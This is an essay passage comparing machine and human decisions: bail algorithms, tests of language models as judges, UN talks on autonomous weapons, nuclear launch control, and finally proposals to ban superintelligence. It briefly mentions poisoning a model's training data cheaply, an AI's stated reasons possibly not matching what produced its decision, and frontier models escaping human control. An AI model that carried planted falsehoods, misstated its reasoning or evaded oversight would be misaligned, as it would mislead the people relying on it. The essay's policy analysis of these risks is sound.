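The best evidence that a machine could improve on judges comes from a study of bail decisions in New York City. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. This makes their decisions unusually easy to score, because a released defendant either returns or doesn't.

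Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about 74 percent of them, and about 15 percent of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, using the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. The algorithm built many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The researchers tested it on cases that were not used to train it.

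Comparing the algorithm with judges is harder for the defendants whom judges jailed, because nobody knows whether they would have returned to court. They might have behaved differently from released defendants with similar records, since the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the file left out. If so, treating the two groups as alike makes the jailed defendants look safer than they were, and makes the algorithm look better than it is for recommending their release.

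The researchers avoided much of this problem by using the differences between judges. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released about 83 percent of defendants. The researchers had the algorithm jail the riskiest of those released until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges, then compared how many defendants missed court under each. The algorithm chose only among people whose outcomes were known, so the comparison did not require guessing what anyone in jail would have done. Fewer defendants missed court under the algorithm, because the stricter judges had drawn the extra people they jailed from every level of risk instead of choosing the riskiest.

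To estimate what would happen if the algorithm decided every case, the researchers had to guess how people whom even lenient judges had jailed would have behaved if released, and they tried a range of assumptions. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, from about 11 in every 100 defendants to about 8.5. Alternatively, they estimated that the city could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The study calls these outcomes "crime", but its main measure is failure to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

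The judges released almost half of the 1 percent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear in court. In *Man and Machine*, a review of this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it copied their general habits but not their inconsistency from case to case.

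### From simulation to the courtroom

Later research is less favourable. Using the same New York records, Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least a fifth of judges made systematic errors of prediction. Results improved when the algorithm replaced judges only where they made these errors. Whether results also improved when it replaced all of their decisions depended on how one weighs a needless jailing against a missed court date.

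The tools American courts use are also much simpler than the one in the study. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most are old-fashioned statistical formulas. The usual measure of such a tool is the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a person who goes on to offend or abscond than to one who doesn't, so a coin toss scores 0.5. In one review of six pretrial tools, scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

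The first randomised field trial tested one of these tools, the Public Safety Assessment, on 1,891 cases in Wisconsin. Judges who saw its recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time but made no fewer mistakes than judges who did not, so adopting a tool and keeping a human in charge does not necessarily improve decisions. The tool's recommendations alone were needlessly harsh compared with the judges' own decisions.

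Whether human oversight helps may depend on the judge. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 62 bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, about nine in ten did worse than the algorithm. The others did better, and seem to have been good at identifying the facts that mattered, such as violence against an adult. An algorithm that beats the average judge would not beat these few, and a human-oversight requirement gives every judge the same power to overrule it.

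### Language models on the bench

Bail decisions depend on a prediction, but most judging means applying law to facts. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, tested language models on this kind of judging by giving them cases that human judges had already decided in experiments.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 federal judges. In the case, an officer appealed his conviction by a war crimes tribunal for aiding atrocities. There were four versions, in which precedent supported either conviction or acquittal and the defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court. Legally, only the precedent should have mattered, but the judges gave it little weight and were easier on the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o, which decided each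 version 25 times, followed precedent regardless of the defendant's character, though it leaned towards upholding convictions. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so only about 40 percent of the time.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case. A badly injured passenger sues the friend who was driving, and her damages for pain and suffering come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. A judge in Wyoming must follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the crash happened. A judge in South Dakota must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, usually the one where both people live. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had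 designed the case in eight versions, varying the court, the place of the crash and which person was more likeable, and had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide one version. Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, and repeated the test on other models.

| Decision-maker | Rulings that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
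| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' 52 percent and GPT-4.1's 50 percent are close, but their errors followed different patterns. The judges' errors were scattered, whereas GPT-4.1 was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming. If Wyoming had adopted it, every litigant in this position would have had the wrong law applied. Three Waymo cars driving into one closed work zone show the same danger of repeated error, which a single average score hides.

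GPT-5's perfect score on 200 rulings is narrower evidence than it might seem. Posner and Saran accept that running a model repeatedly is like questioning one person many times, so the experiment amounts to asking one very consistent judge eight versions of one question. It is also unclear how well a written file represents a trial, where much of the work is deciding which witness to believe.

### Why a correct judgment is hard to measure

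Crashes can be counted without a theory of driving, but Posner and Saran could score the judges only because the experiment's designers had fixed the right answers beforehand. Posner and Saran doubt some of those answers. The South Dakota standard lets a judge weigh several connections to a state, so a judge who chose the law of the place of the crash may have used the discretion it allows. With each version of the case weighted equally, the judges followed Wyoming's rule about 77 percent of the time and gave the expected answer in South Dakota only about 45 percent of the time. On the Wyoming cases alone, GPT-5 still did better than the judges, but their answers no longer look random.

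The judges also avoided the cap on damages, applying it in 31 percent of cases when the law called for it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran think that many of them found it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. The experiment counted this as an error. But in 2019, soon after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the real cap because it violated the right to a jury trial, and courts in more than a dozen states have rejected similar caps. Part of a judge's job is to notice when a law conflicts with a higher one, and a benchmark that scores judges only on whether they follow existing law would count this as failure.

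Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards helps show which rulings a benchmark could test. An examiner can check a ruling against a rule, but when a standard leaves part of the answer to the judge, the examiner has nothing to check that part against. A benchmark could therefore fairly test a machine on filing deadlines or fixed penalties, but hardly on what counts as reasonable care.

Researchers have tried measuring performance against other judges' decisions. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on sentencing in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less and were closer to the judges' average than the individual judges' sentences were. The study treats this as evidence of greater accuracy, which would be right if the judges' errors were random, because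 they would cancel out in the average. But if judges as a group punish rape too lightly, the models do the same more consistently.

Real cases are also hard to use for testing machine judges. Most disputes settle, so published rulings are an unusual sample, and a model may have been trained on them. Appeals don't independently establish the right answer either, since a reversal only shows that other judges disagreed.

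### The case for a human decision

Supporters of a right to a human decision also make arguments that do not depend on accuracy. They hold that a person who loses their liberty, home or children is owed an explanation from someone accountable for it, and a hearing before someone who could be persuaded. They also hold that public power is legitimate only if the public can appoint, criticise and remove the people who exercise it. Some add that letting a machine decide a person's fate offends human dignity, an argument that is strongest when the decision is to kill.

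Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, replied to these arguments in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning and the side effects on society, and concluded that none justifies a general right to a human decision. He argued that human judges are also opaque and biased, and that a person may be better off with a good machine. He would replace the right with one to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its predictions come true at the stated rate, so about 10 percent of the people it gives a 10 percent risk go on to offend. Huq's right would also cover discrimination, privacy and fair procedure.

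Huq's reply is strong on the subject of reasons. In the war crimes experiment, sympathy influenced the judges, but none of them mentioned it in their written reasons. Three of the 31 judges wrote explanations that contradicted their own rulings, which GPT-4o never did. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner objected in an April 2026 lecture that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The experiment suggests the same is true of judges. Written reasons are still useful because the losing party can challenge them on appeal, and a machine can supply them.

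The chance to be heard is a better argument for a ban, though AI judges could partly meet it. In two experiments, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but that the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and explained itself clearly. People seemed to care mainly about whether the judge would be accurate and thorough. Pleas for mercy pose a separate problem. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, it mentioned the defendant's remorse, dismissed it and upheld the conviction more often than before. Developers might be able to change this, but they would then have to decide how merciful the law should be.

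The strongest argument for banning machine judges, even if they make fewer errors than human judges, is about who controls the law. Judges make law as well as apply it, most visibly when they strike down a statute or give meaning to a vague standard. In a country with thousands of judges, anyone who wanted to change the law quietly would have to persuade or intimidate thousands of people. If one model decided every case, a new version or a rewritten instruction could alter every case overnight, and a test the model passed last year would be no protection. Outsiders might also try to tamper with the model. A speaker on a Harvard Law School panel cited Google research showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, also reject the idea that language models can make legal interpretation objective.

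A ban on machine judges doesn't remove this danger. A court system that warns judges whenever they depart from the usual ruling can steer their decisions centrally even if a human signs every judgment, and China's opinion provides for such warnings. The protection is judges' independence, which a government can undermine with or without AI.

The argument about control is also weaker for routine decisions under clear rules. A parliament could pass a statute letting a machine decide parking fines or small debts, with an appeal to a person, and the machine's authority would then come from the parliament. In private arbitration, the parties can agree to use a machine. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some disputes, with a human reviewing its awards. A litigant who would otherwise wait two years for a judge may prefer a machine, and someone who wants to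 forbid that choice needs a reason other than the litigant's interest.

Bail is the hardest case for supporters of a right to a human decision, because the decision takes away a person's liberty but depends largely on a prediction that machines may make better. If the New York estimates are right, up to four in ten of the people in jail could have gone home without any increase in missed court dates, and having had a human decide would be little comfort to them.

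Even there, people would have to make some of the decisions. Suppose one group of defendants has a higher rearrest rate than another, perhaps partly because the police watch it more closely. A tool that is equally well calibrated for both groups will generally flag a larger share of the harmless people in the group with the higher rate. Except in rare cases, no tool can be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have equal false alarm rates. Under Huq's right, someone would still have to choose between these two ideas of fairness, but they would do it once and in public instead of leaving each judge to do it case by case.

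## Autonomous weapons: a ban on machines that target people

Supporters of human judges argue that no machine should decide a person's fate, and in war that decision may be to kill. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026 their experts agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of rules for them, but the bans in those rules mostly repeat existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had asked for a new ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

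### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts' report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that together are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Engaging a target means attacking it. If a soldier sends a drone to search a valley and destroy any tank it finds, the drone is autonomous in this sense, unlike a missile the soldier aims at one particular tank.

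Before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how to read the description, according to a United Nations transcript. A system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. It is autonomous if its operators name only a class of targets and the machine picks the members. It apparently isn't if the operators choose a specific group, such as a particular formation. On that reading, if an officer pointed out a platoon, a swarm of drones could divide its soldiers among themselves as targets and still fall outside the description, although nobody had chosen any soldier individually.

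Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description is very broad in another respect. Earlier drafts covered only components "functionally integrated" with the weapon. Now a sensor that could feed targets to an autonomous weapon may count as part of it, and a government may have to review the sensor's legality too. The description still seems to exclude software that recommends targets to a person who must approve each attack, even if they approve it within seconds.

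The American definition is similar, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Defense Department policy does not ban such weapons, but it requires the military to test their hardware and software and to give them controls that trained operators can readily understand.

### What the laws of war require

Attackers have three main duties under the laws of war, whatever weapon they use. Distinction lets them attack fighters and military objects but never civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions include checking the target, choosing a method that spares civilians as far as feasible, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Attackers must also spare soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

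Courts already judge these decisions against a human standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected excessive civilian casualties. That standard is closer to Britain's "careful and competent" driver than to an average driver, since a commander can't excuse a reckless strike by showing that other commanders are reckless too.

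A machine could plausibly become good at distinction when the target is a tank or a warship. Proportionality is harder to test, because an officer has to weigh civilian lives against a military gain and the law doesn't specify how many lives a given gain justifies. In Kaplow's terms it is a standard rather than a rule, so examiners would struggle to mark a machine's answers, as they would with a machine judge's view of reasonable care. Surrender is difficult because someone who wants to give up will do whatever they think the enemy will understand, such as dropping a rifle or waving a shirt, and the machine has to understand it.

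### The two-tier draft of December 2025

For years the leading proposal in Geneva has been a two-tier rule, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) followed this structure in its draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025.

The draft's first tier prohibited autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with the law. States were not to use an autonomous weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit, or to direct one at civilians. They were also not to make, acquire, store or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

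For all other autonomous weapons, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to exercise it. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon could carry out by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its mission without a person's involvement, even by learning during the operation. It would need a way for operators to switch it off in time, or a way to destroy or disable itself.

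A commander could meet all these conditions without seeing an individual target. The control consists mostly of limits that people set beforehand, so it is looser than Utah's initial requirement that a physician approve each prescription.

### What the September report left out

In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the group works by consensus, so a few states could insist on cuts. In March 2026, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

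Most of the cuts came in the final week, which ended on 4 September. The South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with the draft of June 2026 in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) and found that these safeguards had gone:

- a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon operates
- the ban on using a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit
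- the undertaking not to make, acquire, store or transfer weapons that nobody can use lawfully
- the rule that a weapon may not substantially change its targets or mission without human approval
- a legal review whenever a state modifies a weapon's targeting functions
- a limit on the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.

Russia, India and Israel objected that words such as "traceability" were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered with definitions and said traceability means recording a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that someone can reconstruct them. Türkiye said it was unrealistic to demand absolute predictability from systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was demanding that. Losing traceability matters for any future benchmark because, without records, investigators can hardly find out why a weapon killed the wrong person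 or how often that happens.

Israel argued against the clause on unpredictable effects, saying that the law requires only a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the available information, because battles are unpredictable. The United States thought the clause merely duplicated another that required lawful use. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without complaint and fully reflected existing law. If the United States and Austria were both right about the law, deleting the clause changed no state's duties. The deletion still removed a useful requirement, because engineers can test whether a weapon behaves predictably but cannot test for "lawful use" in general.

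The group also changed the June draft's requirement for "human judgement and control" to a reference to "control and human judgement" in the final report. Portugal, Pakistan and others had opposed the new order because it could allow a machine to have control. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites anonymous sources who said American and Russian diplomats reworked the text in the last 15 hours of the talks and deleted the demand that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Even so, the final report is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

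### The Review Conference

The treaty's 128 member states had to decide in November what to do with the report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the positions they set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans. It said that autonomous weapons could do significantly less harm and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States praised the agreed description and wanted experts to spend several more years on how existing law applies, with states volunteering information about their own practice.

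Austria said that another round of discussion would settle nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. South Africa and Panama also wanted negotiations. France favoured a negotiating mandate but was ready to accept less. India preferred to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye had already stated on the record that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

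The conference ran from 16 to 21 November and ended in a compromise. According to Jurist, the experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it binds them. The United States had argued for voluntary norms and Russia that existing law was enough, while a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pressed for a binding protocol. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it, but under the consensus rule a large majority is not enough.

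Leaving the question open may make drafting easier, because a government risks little by agreeing to text that may stay voluntary. It also gives opponents of a treaty a second chance to block it in 2028. The majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 landmine ban did, though probably without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. Russia and South Africa have warned against moving the talks to another forum.

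### Old bans and a new one

The December draft's main bans covered weapons and attacks that were already illegal, so no army has to give up a weapon it could lawfully use before. Existing law already forbids armies to use indiscriminate weapons of any kind or to attack civilians by any method. Before joining the consensus in September, Türkiye stated for the record that the paragraphs containing the word "must" only express duties that states already have, and that references to human judgement create no new standard. Restating the law can still help, since soldiers and engineers may not know how an old rule applies to a new machine.

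The first tier works more like a performance standard than a ban. A weapon might be forbidden because it can't tell civilians from fighters, for instance, and a later version that could would leave the forbidden class. That standard isn't human performance, though, because a weapon could strike civilians less often than soldiers do and still be illegal, or do worse than the best soldiers and still be capable of lawful use.

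The ICRC proposal would categorically prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. That treaty made no exception for mines that reliably switch themselves off, although these endanger fewer civilians after a war. The United States, which had sought exceptions, never joined. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave because they feared a Russian attack.

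The ICRC gives several reasons for banning these weapons. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. A machine that recognised surrender better than any soldier would address the first concern but not the other two, and a government that wanted to repress its own people would find the improved weapon at least as useful.

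The ICRC would still let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, although these usually have people inside. A machine could therefore kill a crew inside their tank but could not target one of them on foot. This distinction makes more sense as a way to reduce mistakes than as an application of the idea that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Civilians don't use tanks, whereas a bus that carried soldiers this morning may be carrying children by the time a weapon strikes.

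A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would disadvantage an outnumbered army, which might use them to hold a trench that would otherwise need soldiers. It would also be hard to enforce. The same drone can require a pilot's approval for each attack or attack by itself, and the difference may be one software setting. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo but can't easily check that setting, especially in a weapon that destroys itself when it strikes.

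### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. He did not think they had to be perfect, and he cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006 to show how people behave. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half thought civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

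Arkin gave several reasons to expect a robot to behave better than a human soldier. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure of the target, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It may have better sensors than human eyes and can combine information from many sources faster. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes, though soldiers might then stop taking it with them.

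Arkin also thought that robots could avoid a mistake psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members believed that a fighter was descending to attack them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane as climbing. The case supports his view, but it also shows that accurate data from a machine helps little when people misread it.

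Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders and block any that broke them. He did not claim that existing robots were ready, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they could meet a human-performance benchmark.

His argument assumes an army that wants its weapons to obey the law. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Those pilots could see their victims on camera, so better sensors would not have prevented the attacks. A robot with a working ethical governor might have blocked them, but a commander who wants to terrorise a city can leave the governor out, whereas a human pilot can still refuse, desert or testify afterwards.

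### Tolerable error levels

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller extended the benchmark. Governments allow bridges, medicines and aircraft that will occasionally kill somebody, provided the risk stays below a level the public can accept. Simpson and Müller propose that governments set such tolerance levels for autonomous weapons and regulate their design and manufacture accordingly. Their test is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. A robot takes soldiers out of danger, so exposing civilians to more danger in exchange would be unfair.

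This proposal improves on a simple comparison with soldiers because it takes into account who bears the risk as well as how large it is. But one tolerance level could not suit every battlefield. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 percent of fighters and mistakes 5 percent of civilians for fighters. On a stretch of front with 950 fighters and 50 civilians, it would select about 900 fighters and two or three civilians. In a town with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, the same weapon would select about 48 of each, so half the people it attacked would be civilians.

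Soldiers make more mistakes in towns too, so a fair test would compare them with the machine in the same places, as Waymo does when it adjusts for the streets its cars use. Other drivers don't usually try to deceive a self-driving car, but an enemy in war will study a weapon and disguise its own soldiers, or dress civilians as fighters so that the attacker gets the blame. An error rate from last month's tests could be useless once the enemy adapts.

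### Dignity and respect

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them even if they never made an error. In a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, argued that states and individuals have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine. In his view, a killing can be legitimate only if a person has considered whether the use of force is justified. A machine does not consider this even if it always reaches the right answer, he argued, so its performance is irrelevant.

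Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, made a related argument in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He granted that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in some restricted settings. But he holds that even enemies in war owe each other a minimal relationship, in which the attacker recognises the target as a person, and that a robot cannot take part in it. Sparrow has also argued that people should stop driving once cars drive more safely without them, so he does not distrust machines in general.

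Artillery is an obvious problem for this view. A gunner who shells a position ten miles away knows nothing about the people there, and a cruise missile cannot recognise the humanity of the people it hits. If those weapons are compatible with respect, it isn't clear why a drone that gathers more information about its target is not. Asaro can answer that an officer at least decided to shell that position, but an officer also decides to send an autonomous weapon into an area, and may know more about who is there than the gunner did.

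Sparrow concedes much of this. The strongest form of his argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If soldiers merely use the robot as a tool to kill, whether this shows disrespect depends on conventions about what respect requires, which can change. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. Such a ban would rest on principle. But a civilian who had to choose between a 2 percent risk of death from soldiers and a 1 percent risk from robots might well choose the robots, and it would be odd to refuse her in the name of her own dignity.

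### Who answers for a mistake

In his earlier article *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked whom to blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it. The programmers may have warned that the machine could make mistakes, and they can't foresee everything a learning system will do. The commander did not choose the target. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow compared the problem to that of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control fully but are too young to be held responsible themselves. He concluded that armies must not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

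More accurate weapons would cause fewer such deaths, but there would still be no one to blame for the rest, so this objection does not depend on accuracy. But the law could make someone responsible. Britain decided in advance that a company answers for its self-driving cars, and states could likewise make the officer who launches an autonomous weapon answer for the risks they knowingly took. The December draft pointed in this direction, stating that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must ensure individual accountability.

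Responsibility gaps also arise with human soldiers. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had attacked the hospital intentionally. Simpson and Müller would compare this to a well-regulated weapon failing within its tolerance level, a tragedy for which nobody need be guilty. But an investigator could ask the crew in Kunduz what they had believed and why, whereas the September report does not require an autonomous weapon to keep records that would answer the same question.

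### Cheap weapons and easier wars

A government that can fight without losing soldiers may go to war more readily. The UN General Assembly named this danger in resolution 80/57, along with the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, but it also recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. Both effects could occur together. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians per attack but led governments to launch three times as many attacks, civilian deaths would rise by half.

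This objection doesn't depend on how accurately the weapon picks its targets, and greater accuracy could even strengthen it by making attacks more politically acceptable. In theory, critics who make this argument should change their minds if autonomous weapons turned out to deter wars, or if a ban left the weapons only in the hands of governments that ignore it. Neither is easy to measure, and historians still disagree about whether earlier weapons made war more or less likely.

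### Error rates in recent wars

No army appears to have published an error rate for autonomous weapons in combat, let alone one that outsiders could compare with soldiers' results. UN investigators reported in 2021 that fighters in Libya had faced Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The investigators did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating autonomously.

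Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight had raised the share of drones in Ukraine that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A pilot still chose the target, so most of these drones would fall outside the Geneva description. The hit rate also doesn't measure how often a drone is aimed at the wrong person.

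The best-known error rate for AI targeting comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It also reported that the army had checked several hundred of the system's selections and found about 90 percent of them correct. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that analysts use to cross-check intelligence.

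Lavender chose names and people approved the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon either. It is more useful as evidence about human oversight. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds provides little more protection than a judge who signs every draft. Under the September description, such a system falls outside the new rules as long as a person approves the attack. The 90 percent figure also can't be compared with human performance, because nobody has published how accurate analysts' lists were without the software.

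One of the few error rates for a heavily automated weapon comes from air defence. According to a 2017 study by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot system for the US Army, American Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two of those engagements destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. That is an error rate of 18 percent, though 11 engagements are far too few for a reliable estimate. Hawley traced the failures partly to crews who trusted the machine too much and had too little training to question it.

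Human performance is just as poorly measured. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal published the results of visits to nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq. They found that about one in five strikes by the American-led coalition had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. The standard for an autonomous weapon would therefore have been almost impossible or very lenient, depending on whether testers used the official record or the journalists' figure.

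Arkin's prediction and the claim that machines will always do worse are both untested, so for now both call for caution. Governments could start to fill these gaps by keeping the records the June draft would have required and letting outside investigators study them. An army has few reasons to do this voluntarily, since the records could become evidence against its own officers.

### Nuclear launch decisions

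Governments agree more readily about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of every step critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Congress wrote into law that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

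The case for a ban does not need to assume that people decide well. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Another officer might have judged differently. But nobody can meaningfully compare a machine with people on this task, because people have never launched a nuclear weapon by mistake, so their error rate is unknown. If people would cause an accidental nuclear war once in 500 years, then by the rule for rare harms a machine would have to run for about 1,500 years without one to show that it was no worse. Simulations would be quicker, but their results would depend on what the designers assumed about an event that has never happened.

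A few strategists disagree. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster missiles could leave an American president too little time to respond, so the United States needed an automated system to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s. It could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, though people reportedly had to take the last step. Automated retaliation might deter an enemy, but it would also turn a false alarm like Petrov's into a war.

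The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still analyse the warning data and draw up the options, and a president with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on both. Russia did not join either pledge. When the General Assembly called in late 2025 for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, more than 110 states voted in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against. The pledges include no inspections, so each government has to trust the others to leave the decision to a person.

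## Frontier models: calls to prohibit superintelligence

Frontier models raise the same difficulty as nuclear launch decisions, because the accident people fear has never happened and nobody can measure how likely it is. Some scientists and legislators fear that the successors of these models could escape human control, an accident that might happen only once. Since October 2025 they have campaigned to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. AI companies and two American states have instead settled on requiring stronger safeguards for models that reach a dangerous level of ability.

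### Why beating people is no reassurance

A car that drives better than people makes its passengers safer. If an AI agent beats people on tests of finding security flaws, raising money and persuading strangers, its scores are evidence of both value and danger, because those skills make it more useful but also harder to stop if it pursues something its developers did not intend.

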